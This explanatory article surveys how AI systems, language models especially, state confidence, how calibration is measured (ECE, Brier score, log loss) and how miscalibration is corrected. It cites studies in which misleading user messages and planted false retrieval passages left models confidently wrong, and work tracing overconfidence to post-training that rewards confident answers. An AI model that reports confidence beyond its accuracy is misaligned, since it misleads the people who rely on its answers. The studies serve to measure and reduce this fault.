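**Confidence stated in words** is the model's answer when someone asks how sure it is. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), an opinion paper, argues that this answer is just more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. The numbers often resemble those people give. When Michael and colleagues asked models to estimate how long people would live, 91% of the confidence figures from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five.

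A false document can raise all of these scores together. Suppose a system looks up a building and gives the language model an old record that wrongly calls the building a barracks. "Barracks" becomes a very likely next token. Ten repeated answers will probably agree because they all rely on the same record, just as the 100 sensor readings shared the same offset. If the user asks how sure the model is, its reply also draws on that record.

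In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading user input affects each kind of score. They asked a model a question, then sent a message meant to make it change its answer. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on trivia questions.

| Confidence score | Calibration error before the message | Calibration error after it |
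|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 6 | 26 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 20 | 28 |
| Confidence stated in words | 22 | 42 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is true | 23 | 32 |

The error also rose in most of the other tests, which covered two more small models and two more sets of questions. In one of the exceptions, the error in Llama's agreement score fell from 33 to 30 points on a set of science questions.

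### False passages beside a correct one

Many commercial systems search a collection of documents and give the language model the passages they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested how models' stated confidence changes when those passages are bad. They used four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, small by current standards: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. Their four question sets included real search queries and questions that require combining several facts. Three of the sets had 800 questions and the fourth had 150.

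Every model had an average calibration error above 40 points when given passages from an ordinary search of Wikipedia. To find out why, Liu and colleagues gave each model a passage containing the correct answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages written by another AI model. The unhelpful passages were irrelevant, were related to the topic but uninformative, or supported a wrong answer. The researchers also tested Llama without the correct passage.

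| Passages given to Llama 3.1 | Average calibration error (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 9 |
| Correct passage and two related ones | 14 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant ones | 16 |
| Correct passage and two supporting a wrong answer | 45–53, depending on the order |
| Related passages only | 26 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 27 |
| Passages supporting a wrong answer only | 78 |

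Liu and colleagues report confidence changes for Llama and one DeepSeek model on two of the question sets. When they added the false passages, both models gave many more wrong answers, but their average confidence hardly changed. Calibration error therefore rose by 32 points for Llama and 35 for DeepSeek, from about 10.

Adding irrelevant or merely related passages raised the models' average confidence, even though the passages contained nothing to justify the increase. They affected calibration much less than false passages did.

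False passages also made Llama's confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 68% to between 29% and 40%. When that chance is below 50%, an operator who discards the least confident answers will tend to discard the correct ones.

One question was about the home planet of a character's father in *The Simpsons*. One passage gave the correct answer, Rigel VII, and two others gave different planets. Llama's reasoning mentioned the conflict, but its answer was one of the wrong planets, with a stated confidence of 80%.

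Liu and colleagues then retrained the models to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on what they had learned in training when passages contradicted each other or none helped. To produce examples, they had each model answer questions 16 times, judging the passages before giving an answer and a confidence. They kept the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly, applied these rules and gave a confidence close to the outcome, which left about 2,000 examples per model.

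Retraining reduced the average calibration error across the four models from about 41 points to 30. Putting the rules in the prompt without retraining reduced it to 35, and retraining on answers and confidence figures without the reasoning barely changed it. The error fell more with passages from a real search engine, from 49 points to 30. In the *Simpsons* example, the retrained Llama stated 10% confidence. Accuracy rose by one or two points in three of the models but fell by about 5% in Llama.

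An error of 30 points is still large. Liu and colleagues cite a view that anything above 25 is unsatisfactory. All four retrained models averaged above that in the main test, and three of the four did with the search engine's passages. Every training example that contained a false passage also contained the correct one. If every record about a building repeats the same mistake, no contradiction triggers the first rule. Relying on what the model learned in training would not help much either if it learned nothing about the building.

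### Where the overconfidence comes from

Part of the cause is how companies turn a language model into an assistant. A model first learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. Post-training raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on average and calibration error by 13. The chat format, which labels each message as the user's or the assistant's, added almost 3 more points of calibration error.

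Language models may stay confident partly because of how they are post-trained. In a common form of post-training, a second model scores the answers, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that such scoring models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher, depending on the measure, when the answer appeared to be the model's own. They tested all four options of each question, so the effect is not simply a preference for answers the model would have chosen. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score reduced the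 calibration error considerably.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence. The researchers used two models with 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced each wrong answer with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged and asked for the rating again. A rating that tracked correctness should usually have risen. It rose in some cases, but in others it barely moved or fell sharply.

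In the cases with a sharp fall, where the model had been more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one, Zhao and colleagues traced the high confidence ratings mainly to a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Removing under 1% of the connections between components eliminated about three quarters of the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones. Much the same components mattered across question sets, which suggests a general tendency in the model rather than a response to particular questions.

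Adjusting ten components while the models were running cut calibration error on one question set from 49 points to 11 in one model and from 57 to 2 in the other. A lower calibration error does not show that the new confidence ratings are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method also requires access to a model's internal workings, which users of commercial models rarely have.

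### Commercial models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them commercial models available in 2025, and published their analysis plan beforehand so that they could not choose a more favourable one later. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

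The life-expectancy questions show this most clearly, because official mortality tables give the true probability of each answer. When a guess had to fall within one year of a person's age at death, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. When it had to fall within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81%, but the true probability was 92%. Models that reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 4 points, compared with 15 for the others.

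Each question stated the margin, so the models had information about how hard the task was. Distortion can make a task harder without leaving any visible sign in the input, so good results on these questions may not carry over to distorted inputs.

The best recent models are about as well calibrated as a person on ordinary questions, according to *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026). It tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model's score was the average squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating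 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models with evidence that was hard to find. Six models answered each of 41 questions about invented financial documents three times. In one condition they had only the documents containing the answers, and in the other they had to search a larger folder. The extra documents were irrelevant rather than false.

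All six models were less accurate with the larger folder, by between 4 and 18 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always stated a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98%, but about 82% of them were right with either folder. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated 90% or more, its confidence averaged about 94%, and it was right 95% of the time with the small folder and 89% with the large one. Sánchez found that his automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the real gaps are probably smaller.

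Liu and colleagues gave their small models evidence for a wrong answer, but neither of these tests did. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) comes closer by using a misleading cue that resembles a shortcut feature. Lee showed six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old the most casual, so a model that took formality as a sign of age would match them incorrectly.

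| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek V4 assigned the teenager's answer to an adult in 90% of trials, and it had the highest average confidence of the six models. Lee chose the three texts because they ran against the stereotype, so her figures don't measure how often models make this mistake on ordinary writing.

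She also added a sentence telling the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience. One model improved by 21 points and another reached a near-perfect score. The three weakest models, whose stated confidence had been between 73% and 88%, did not detectably improve.

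## How miscalibration is measured and when the measurement misses it

The calibration errors of 9 to 78 points that Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 are averages over many answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that existing calibration measures need only a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether it was right, yet research on new language models often leaves them out. Developers leave them out too, according to Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 included detailed calibration curves, but Hu and colleagues found no later major release that explicitly evaluated calibration.

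### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram is a graph of accuracy against confidence. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence scores and plots one point per group, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. The points for a perfectly calibrated system lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. If the Air Force program gave every answer a confidence score of 90%, its diagram would have a single point far below the diagonal, at 90% confidence and 25% accuracy.

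Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal. Larger groups count for more:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. For 100 answers in three groups, the calculation might look like this:

| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
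|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 11 (55%) | 5 points | 1 point |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points | 3 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 40 (80%) | 16 points | 8 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 12 points. This system is right 72% of the time overall, so it could reduce its ECE to zero by stating 72% confidence for every answer. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a low ECE can be misleading for this reason.

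### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For a system that always says 90% and is right 25% of the time, the score is

0.25 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.61

If the same system said 25% every time, it would score 0.19. The ConfidenceBench results were also Brier scores.

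If an answer has a probability p of being right and the system states c, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The system can affect only the second term, which is zero when c equals p. Any other value of c gives a worse expected score, so the measure is strictly proper. ECE is not strictly proper, since the system that always reports 72% gets a perfect ECE whatever the true probability of each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends calibration measures derived from proper scores when a system's confidence determines whether it may act.

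As Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain, a result from 1973 splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate term

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination measures how much accuracy differs between answers with different confidence scores. The base-rate term depends only on the overall share of right answers. The table applies these terms to three systems that are each right 25% of the time. The third is the hypothetical program that gives 96% confidence to every right answer and 88% to every wrong one.

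| Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 96% if right, 88% if wrong | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

The third system has a Brier score nearly as bad as the first's, although its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The second has the best Brier score of the three but can't separate them at all. A developer who saw only the total Brier scores would probably discard the third system, even though it is the most useful.

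Log loss is also strictly proper. For each answer, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what turned out to be true: −log(c) for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certainty. For a system that is right 25% of the time, using natural logarithms:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log loss |
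|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 1.75 |
| 99% | 0.74 | 3.46 |
| 99.99% | 0.75 | 6.91 |

The Brier score levels off at 0.75, while log loss keeps rising. A single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the average log loss infinite. Log loss is therefore useful if confident mistakes are very harmful, but one error in the answer key can dominate the result.

### Grouping and small samples

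Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher groups the confidence scores. Suppose a system gives 82% confidence to 100 answers, all of them right, and 88% to another 100, of which 70 are right. In a single group from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. If the researcher splits the group at 85%, confidence and accuracy differ by 18 points in each half, so the ECE is 18 points.

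Smaller groups can make a perfectly calibrated system look miscalibrated. If such a system gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average, just by chance. ECE counts a gap in either direction as positive, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. With 2,000 answers in the group, the average difference falls to 0.7 points.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 test images and 15 groups of equal width, the most common choice. The expected calibration error (ECE) was consistently well above zero. They found that this distortion is worst for perfectly calibrated systems, and that using groups with equal numbers of answers reduces it.

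The distortion can lead developers to choose the wrong fix. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of adjusting the scores of ten image classifiers. The method with the lowest error by the usual ECE was also the best by their best estimate of the true error for only three classifiers. With their own version of ECE, which increases the number of groups for as long as accuracy keeps rising from one group to the next, the two matched for seven. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction from some of the answers and measures how much it improves the scores on others, so chance patterns in the first set don't inflate the result.

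Many of the gaps in Liu and colleagues' tests are 30 points or more, which is too large to be due to chance. A difference of two or three points between systems tested on a few hundred questions may be due to chance alone.

### Errors that cancel across subgroups

Suppose a program identifies 500 vehicles in daylight and 500 at dusk, always with 80% confidence. It is right 95% of the time in daylight and 65% at dusk. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and the reliability diagram looks perfect. But the confidence scores an analyst sees at dusk are 15 points too high. Grouping the answers differently by confidence would not reveal this, because they all have the same score.

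The remedy is to check each subgroup separately. A system is multicalibrated if, for every confidence level p and every group g in a chosen collection,

P(correct | stated confidence = p, case in group g) = p

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent discrimination against parts of a population. The groups can overlap, so one image might belong to "dusk", "truck" and "northern sector". They can include any group that a sufficiently simple rule can pick out from the data. The paper shows that a developer can add multicalibration to an existing model with almost no loss of accuracy. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes a weaker condition, multiaccuracy, which only requires the average prediction in each group to match the average outcome. Checking for multiaccuracy would be enough to detect the fault at dusk.

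Multicalibration requires data that record whatever defines each group. If nobody noted the time of day, the developer can't pick out the images taken at dusk. Multicalibration would also do little for buildings that have changed use since the last survey, because an outdated register doesn't distinguish them from buildings that haven't.

Subgroup results can also look good when the confidence score depends only on the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers, and a score that reflected only how hard the question was. The score did well on both calibration and ranking, and a right answer would outscore a wrong one about 83% of the time. But all ten answers to a question get the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

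### Agents that take many steps

Developers can measure an AI agent's calibration on each step of a task, such as searching for a document, reading it and acting on the contents, or on the task as a whole. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration on each step does not guarantee good calibration on the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the agent states 50% confidence in each. It is perfectly calibrated on both steps, and multiplying the two gives 25% for the task. But if both steps rely on the same document, they may succeed or fail together, and the true chance of completing the task is then 50%. If success at the first step always causes failure at the second, the true chance is zero.

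For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With two steps at 90% and a correlation of 0.5, the agent completes the task 85.5% of the time, compared with 81% if the steps were independent. A false record that the agent reads early on could produce this kind of correlation, since every later step may depend on it.

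Lin and colleagues propose asking an agent at several checkpoints for the probability that it will complete the whole task, then calculating a separate ECE for each checkpoint. They tested this with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. Averaging over the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

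Testers can also overestimate how much data they have. A run of 50 steps gives 50 confidence scores but only one final outcome. Treating those scores as 50 independent results is the same mistake as counting three copies of one report as three reports. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) acknowledges that margins of error calculated over individual steps are too narrow for this reason.

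### When the answer key shares the error

All these measures compare confidence with recorded outcomes, so their accuracy depends on the accuracy of the record. If the record comes from the same biased source as the inputs, a badly miscalibrated system can appear well calibrated.

Suppose a system identifies 1,000 sites as military, each with 90% confidence. It relies on an old register of buildings, and the testers check its answers against the same register. The register lists 900 of the sites as military, but inspectors who visited all of them would find that only 600 are.

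| Measure | Checked against the register | Checked on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | 90% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 points | 30 points |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Log loss | 0.33 | 0.98 |

At least 300 of the system's answers are wrong but match the register, so all the measures miss them. Using more sites would only make the false result look more certain. With 1,000 sites, the testers would report 90% accuracy with a margin of error of about 2 points. If they instead sent inspectors to 50 sites chosen at random, they would expect to find about 30 military ones, with a margin of error of about 14 points, easily narrow enough to rule out 90%. For the vaccine surveys, the CDC's count provided an independent check, since none of them had used it to adjust its results.

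Language-model researchers also have difficulty establishing which answers are right, because a question can have many acceptable answers and human judges are expensive. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used software to judge which answers were right, and only 14 of those 61 checked the software against human judgement.

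Mistakes by the judge matter most when they are related to the confidence score. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that unrelated mistakes make a confidence score look less informative than it is but don't systematically favour one type of score over another. Related mistakes do favour some types, and their main example is answer length. Some methods give long answers low confidence because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. Software that judges answers by counting words shared with a reference answer also tends to reject long ones, even if they are right. The confidence score then appears to predict errors partly because the score and the software's judgments both depend on length.

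Santilli and colleagues tested this by using answer length as a confidence score. It performed competitively when answers were judged by word overlap or similarity of wording, but ranked last when the judge was another language model. Language-model judges also agreed most closely with human judgments of 450 answers. The researchers still recommend testing any such judge against people first, and warn that using the same model to produce the confidence scores and judge the answers could create a new shared bias.

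Ilia and Aziz compared seven kinds of confidence score on 300 questions, using answers from four small models. They ranked the scores first with human judges and then with software judges of varying quality. Poor software judges hurt the rankings of the best scores most. For one model answering trivia questions, the score that ranked first with human judges fell to an average rank of 6.3 out of 7 with poor software judges, while the score that had ranked last rose to 1.3.

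Even more reliable judges can distort measured accuracy. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) used a language model to judge whether agents had succeeded and found that it agreed with experts 90–95% of the time. If the remaining errors were all in the same direction, measured accuracy would be off by 5 to 10 percentage points, which is as large as many of the calibration gaps researchers report.

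*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using a human-checked sample to correct for an LLM judge's errors. Suppose the sample shows that the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it accepts 55% of all answers, the true accuracy is (55 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 50%. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this correction can fail when researchers estimate the judge's error rates once and apply them to several models. The comparison may then favour the worse model with apparently high confidence. Using the correction to measure calibration would also require the judge's error rates to hold within each confidence group.

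Human labels can also hide uncertainty. If 26 people see a cat in a blurred image and 25 see a dog, a majority vote records "cat", just as it would if all 51 had seen a cat. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) adjusted the confidence of small models to fit either majority votes or the full spread of opinion. The models fitted to majority votes always matched the spread less well. Their Brier scores were worse by at most 0.003 for images, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for questions about whether one sentence follows from another, on which people disagree more.

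### A health score that predicted cost instead of need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a real counterpart to the hospital model that learned to predict bills. American health systems used this commercial program to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type assessed about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the scores, input data and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

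The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the next year. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk automatically qualified for the care programme. For those between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their doctor considered whether they should join.

The score passed a subgroup calibration test when judged by cost, because Black and White patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

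The risk score was not calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The score could still be calibrated for cost because about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including difficulty in getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination.

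"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated that removing the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same risk score would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors corrected little of this disparity. Among the patients who joined the care programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if staff had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

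To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each model had to predict.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
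| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

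The manufacturer had some reason to choose cost as the label, since the care programme was partly meant to save money and the industry usually used cost. The health measures are also imperfect. A count of chronic conditions includes only diagnosed ones, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the real gap may be larger. But testing against cost could not have revealed the problem, even with separate results for each race.

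### Cases that nobody checks

Accurate outcome data can still mislead if they cover only the cases that people acted on. Suppose a system gives 500 sites a 90% chance of being weapons depots and another 500 a 10% chance. Inspectors visit the first 500 and find 450 depots, so the system appears perfectly calibrated. Nobody visits the others, which include 200 depots rather than the 50 that the scores imply. Across all 1,000 sites, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 15 points.

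Inspecting a small random sample of the rejected sites would reveal the error. In a sample of 50, the inspectors would find about 20 depots on average, compared with five if the scores were right.

Acting on a score can also produce the outcomes that seem to confirm it. Obermeyer and colleagues note that policing software predicts recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. If the police send more officers to a district because of its high score, they will record more offences there, and the score will look accurate even if the district has no more crime than its neighbours.

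Acting on a score may also change the outcome it predicts. A patient with a high risk score may get extra care and stay well, which makes the score look like a false alarm. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider this because the scores they studied determined who received care. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect on their health measures.

### What a sound test needs

The register example shows why the labels must come from a source the system did not use, such as a site visit, a laboratory result or a person who has not seen the system's answer. The labels must also record what the user needs to know. Cost data, for example, were accurate but were the wrong labels for finding the sickest patients.

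Testers should draw cases from the places, seasons, instruments and users the system will have in use, and include a random sample of cases that nobody would normally follow up. For agents, they should count whole tasks and also report each stage separately.

Ordinary cases may contain few examples of bias, so testers also need to distort some inputs, in steps of increasing severity. For the sensor with 10 metres of noise, such a test can reveal that after four readings the software always states 95% confidence that the object is within 10 metres of its estimate.

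| Offset added to every reading | Stated confidence | How often the object is within 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 95% | 95% |
| 5 m | 95% | 84% |
| 10 m | 95% | 50% |
| 20 m | 95% | 2% |
| 30 m | 95% | 0.003% |

On average across these five rows, the system is right less than half the time, but it is reliable with no offset, somewhat overconfident at 5 metres and useless by 20. An engineer could use the separate rows to decide how accurately the sensor must be adjusted before anyone relies on the score.

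Finally, testers should report results for each subgroup at each level of distortion, which takes a lot of data. To measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points, they need about 250 independently checked answers. Five subgroups at four levels of distortion would require 5,000, and the test would still cover only the distortions the testers thought to include. The Air Force, for example, discovered its program's overconfidence because the testers tried a second sensor.

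## The view that the confidence score can be corrected

If testing shows that a system is right only 50% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, an engineer can correct the score. Many researchers see miscalibration as a measurable fault with standard repairs. Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that simple techniques could remedy it in neural networks, although they could not yet explain why newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones.

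Later models seem to need less correction. Dogah cites a finding by Wiles and colleagues that larger models with more pretraining data tend to be more accurate and better calibrated on unfamiliar data. Removing the score could leave people worse off. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) argue that a 70% probability of cancer gives a doctor more information than the label "cancer" alone. The doctor might order another test at 70% and start treatment at 99%.

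### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks. It has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Divide all the model's internal scores by a constant, T, before applying the softmax formula.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the cases set aside.
4. Use the same T for every later case.

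For a choice between two answers whose scores differ by d, this gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

A score difference of 4 gives 98% confidence when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2. Values of T below 1 raise confidence. Changing T does not change which score is highest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

The method assumes that the model will be as overconfident in use as it was on the cases set aside. It also can't lower confidence below 50% when there are two possible answers, because the model chooses the one it rates more likely, so no value of T could make its confidence match an accuracy of 25%.

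### Base-rate correction

A score can also go wrong because the thing it refers to has become rarer. Suppose half the vehicles in a classifier's training images were launchers, but only a tenth of the vehicles in the field are. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the standard correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. With two possible answers, it is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

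A score of 90% means odds of 9:1. The base-rate odds have fallen by a factor of 9, from 1:1 to 1:9, so the new odds are 9 × 1/9, or 1:1. The corrected score is 50%.

This correction assumes that only the mix of launchers and trucks has changed, not how each looks, and that the original score was calibrated for the old mix. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, give medical diagnosis as an example, since a disease may be more common in one place than another but have the same symptoms in both.

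If the new base rate is unknown, an algorithm can estimate it from unlabelled cases. It corrects the scores using a first guess at the rate, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. Alexandari and colleagues found that this works very well if the scores are calibrated first.

A faulty sensor can make the algorithm's corrected scores badly wrong. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of launchers and 10% of trucks. If a tenth of vehicles are launchers, it flags 18% of all vehicles, and half of those are launchers. Now suppose a sensor fault makes it flag half of all trucks, which raises the share of vehicles flagged to 54%. The algorithm assumes that only the proportion of launchers can have changed, so it estimates that 55% of vehicles are launchers. It then gives each flagged vehicle a corrected score of 92%, although only 17% of flagged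 vehicles are launchers.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting makes old test cases resemble the new ones by counting some more heavily than others. The weight of each old case is

w = share of such cases in the new data / share in the old data

For example, the vehicle program that always reports 80% confidence was right 95% of the time in daylight and 65% at dusk, on a test set split equally between the two. If the operators will use it at dusk 80% of the time, each dusk image gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each daylight image a weight of 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 71%, so the developer would lower the score to 71%. The developer needs images from the new setting to estimate the shares, but doesn't need to label them.

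*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this correction to work. The same input must still mean the same thing, and the old data must cover every kind of case in the new data. An outdated register breaks the first condition. The entry "barracks" is as common as before, so its weight is 1, but some of the buildings listed as barracks are now clinics.

The second condition can fail in practice even if it holds in theory. If only 10 of 1,000 old images show dusk, each dusk image gets a weight of 80, and the weighted test is only about as precise as one with 16 images. Dong and colleagues also criticise importance weighting as unstable when weights are large.

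They prove that a change in the mix of cases does not harm calibration if, among cases with the same score, the average true probability of each answer stays the same. If the vehicle program were right 80% of the time both in daylight and at dusk, its score would need no correction for any mix of the two.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one a chosen share of the time. At a 2022 workshop on AI in the US Army, summarised in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth gave the example of a grainy picture that could show a squirrel, a weasel or a muskrat, but certainly not a truck. For a 95% target, the procedure is:

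1. Take labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each, calculate how poorly the right answer fits the model's prediction, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
2. Find the value that 95% of these misfit scores fall below. Suppose it is 0.93.
3. For a new case, include every answer with a misfit score below that value. Here, that means every answer to which the model gives more than 7%.

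The sets will contain the right answer about 95% of the time, however poor the model is, as long as the new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. A poor model produces larger sets. Roth warned that the 95% is an average over all cases, so the sets could miss the right answer every time for a group that makes up less than 5% of the population. Developers can set a separate threshold for each group, but people often belong to several groups at once.

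Weighted conformal prediction applies importance weights to the old cases in step 2. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the method's guarantee is exact only when the weights are known, and in practice developers must estimate them. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes a version that gives recent cases more weight, for use when conditions drift gradually. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a 2023 limit on how much coverage such methods can lose. The limit depends on how much the new cases differ from the old, which the developer may not know.

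Adaptive, or online, conformal prediction adjusts the threshold as outcomes arrive. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) tests it with a 90% target and a step size of 0.05, so the threshold rises by 0.045 after each prediction set that misses the right answer and falls by 0.005 after each set that contains it. The rises and falls balance when one set in ten misses.

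The adaptive version can cope with shifts that nobody predicted, but it needs the right answer after each case. A weather forecaster gets this feedback the next day, while the operator of a targeting program may never get it. The other methods in this section do not need continuing feedback. Temperature scaling and ordinary conformal prediction need labelled cases once, in advance. Base-rate correction and importance weighting can then adjust to new data without labels.

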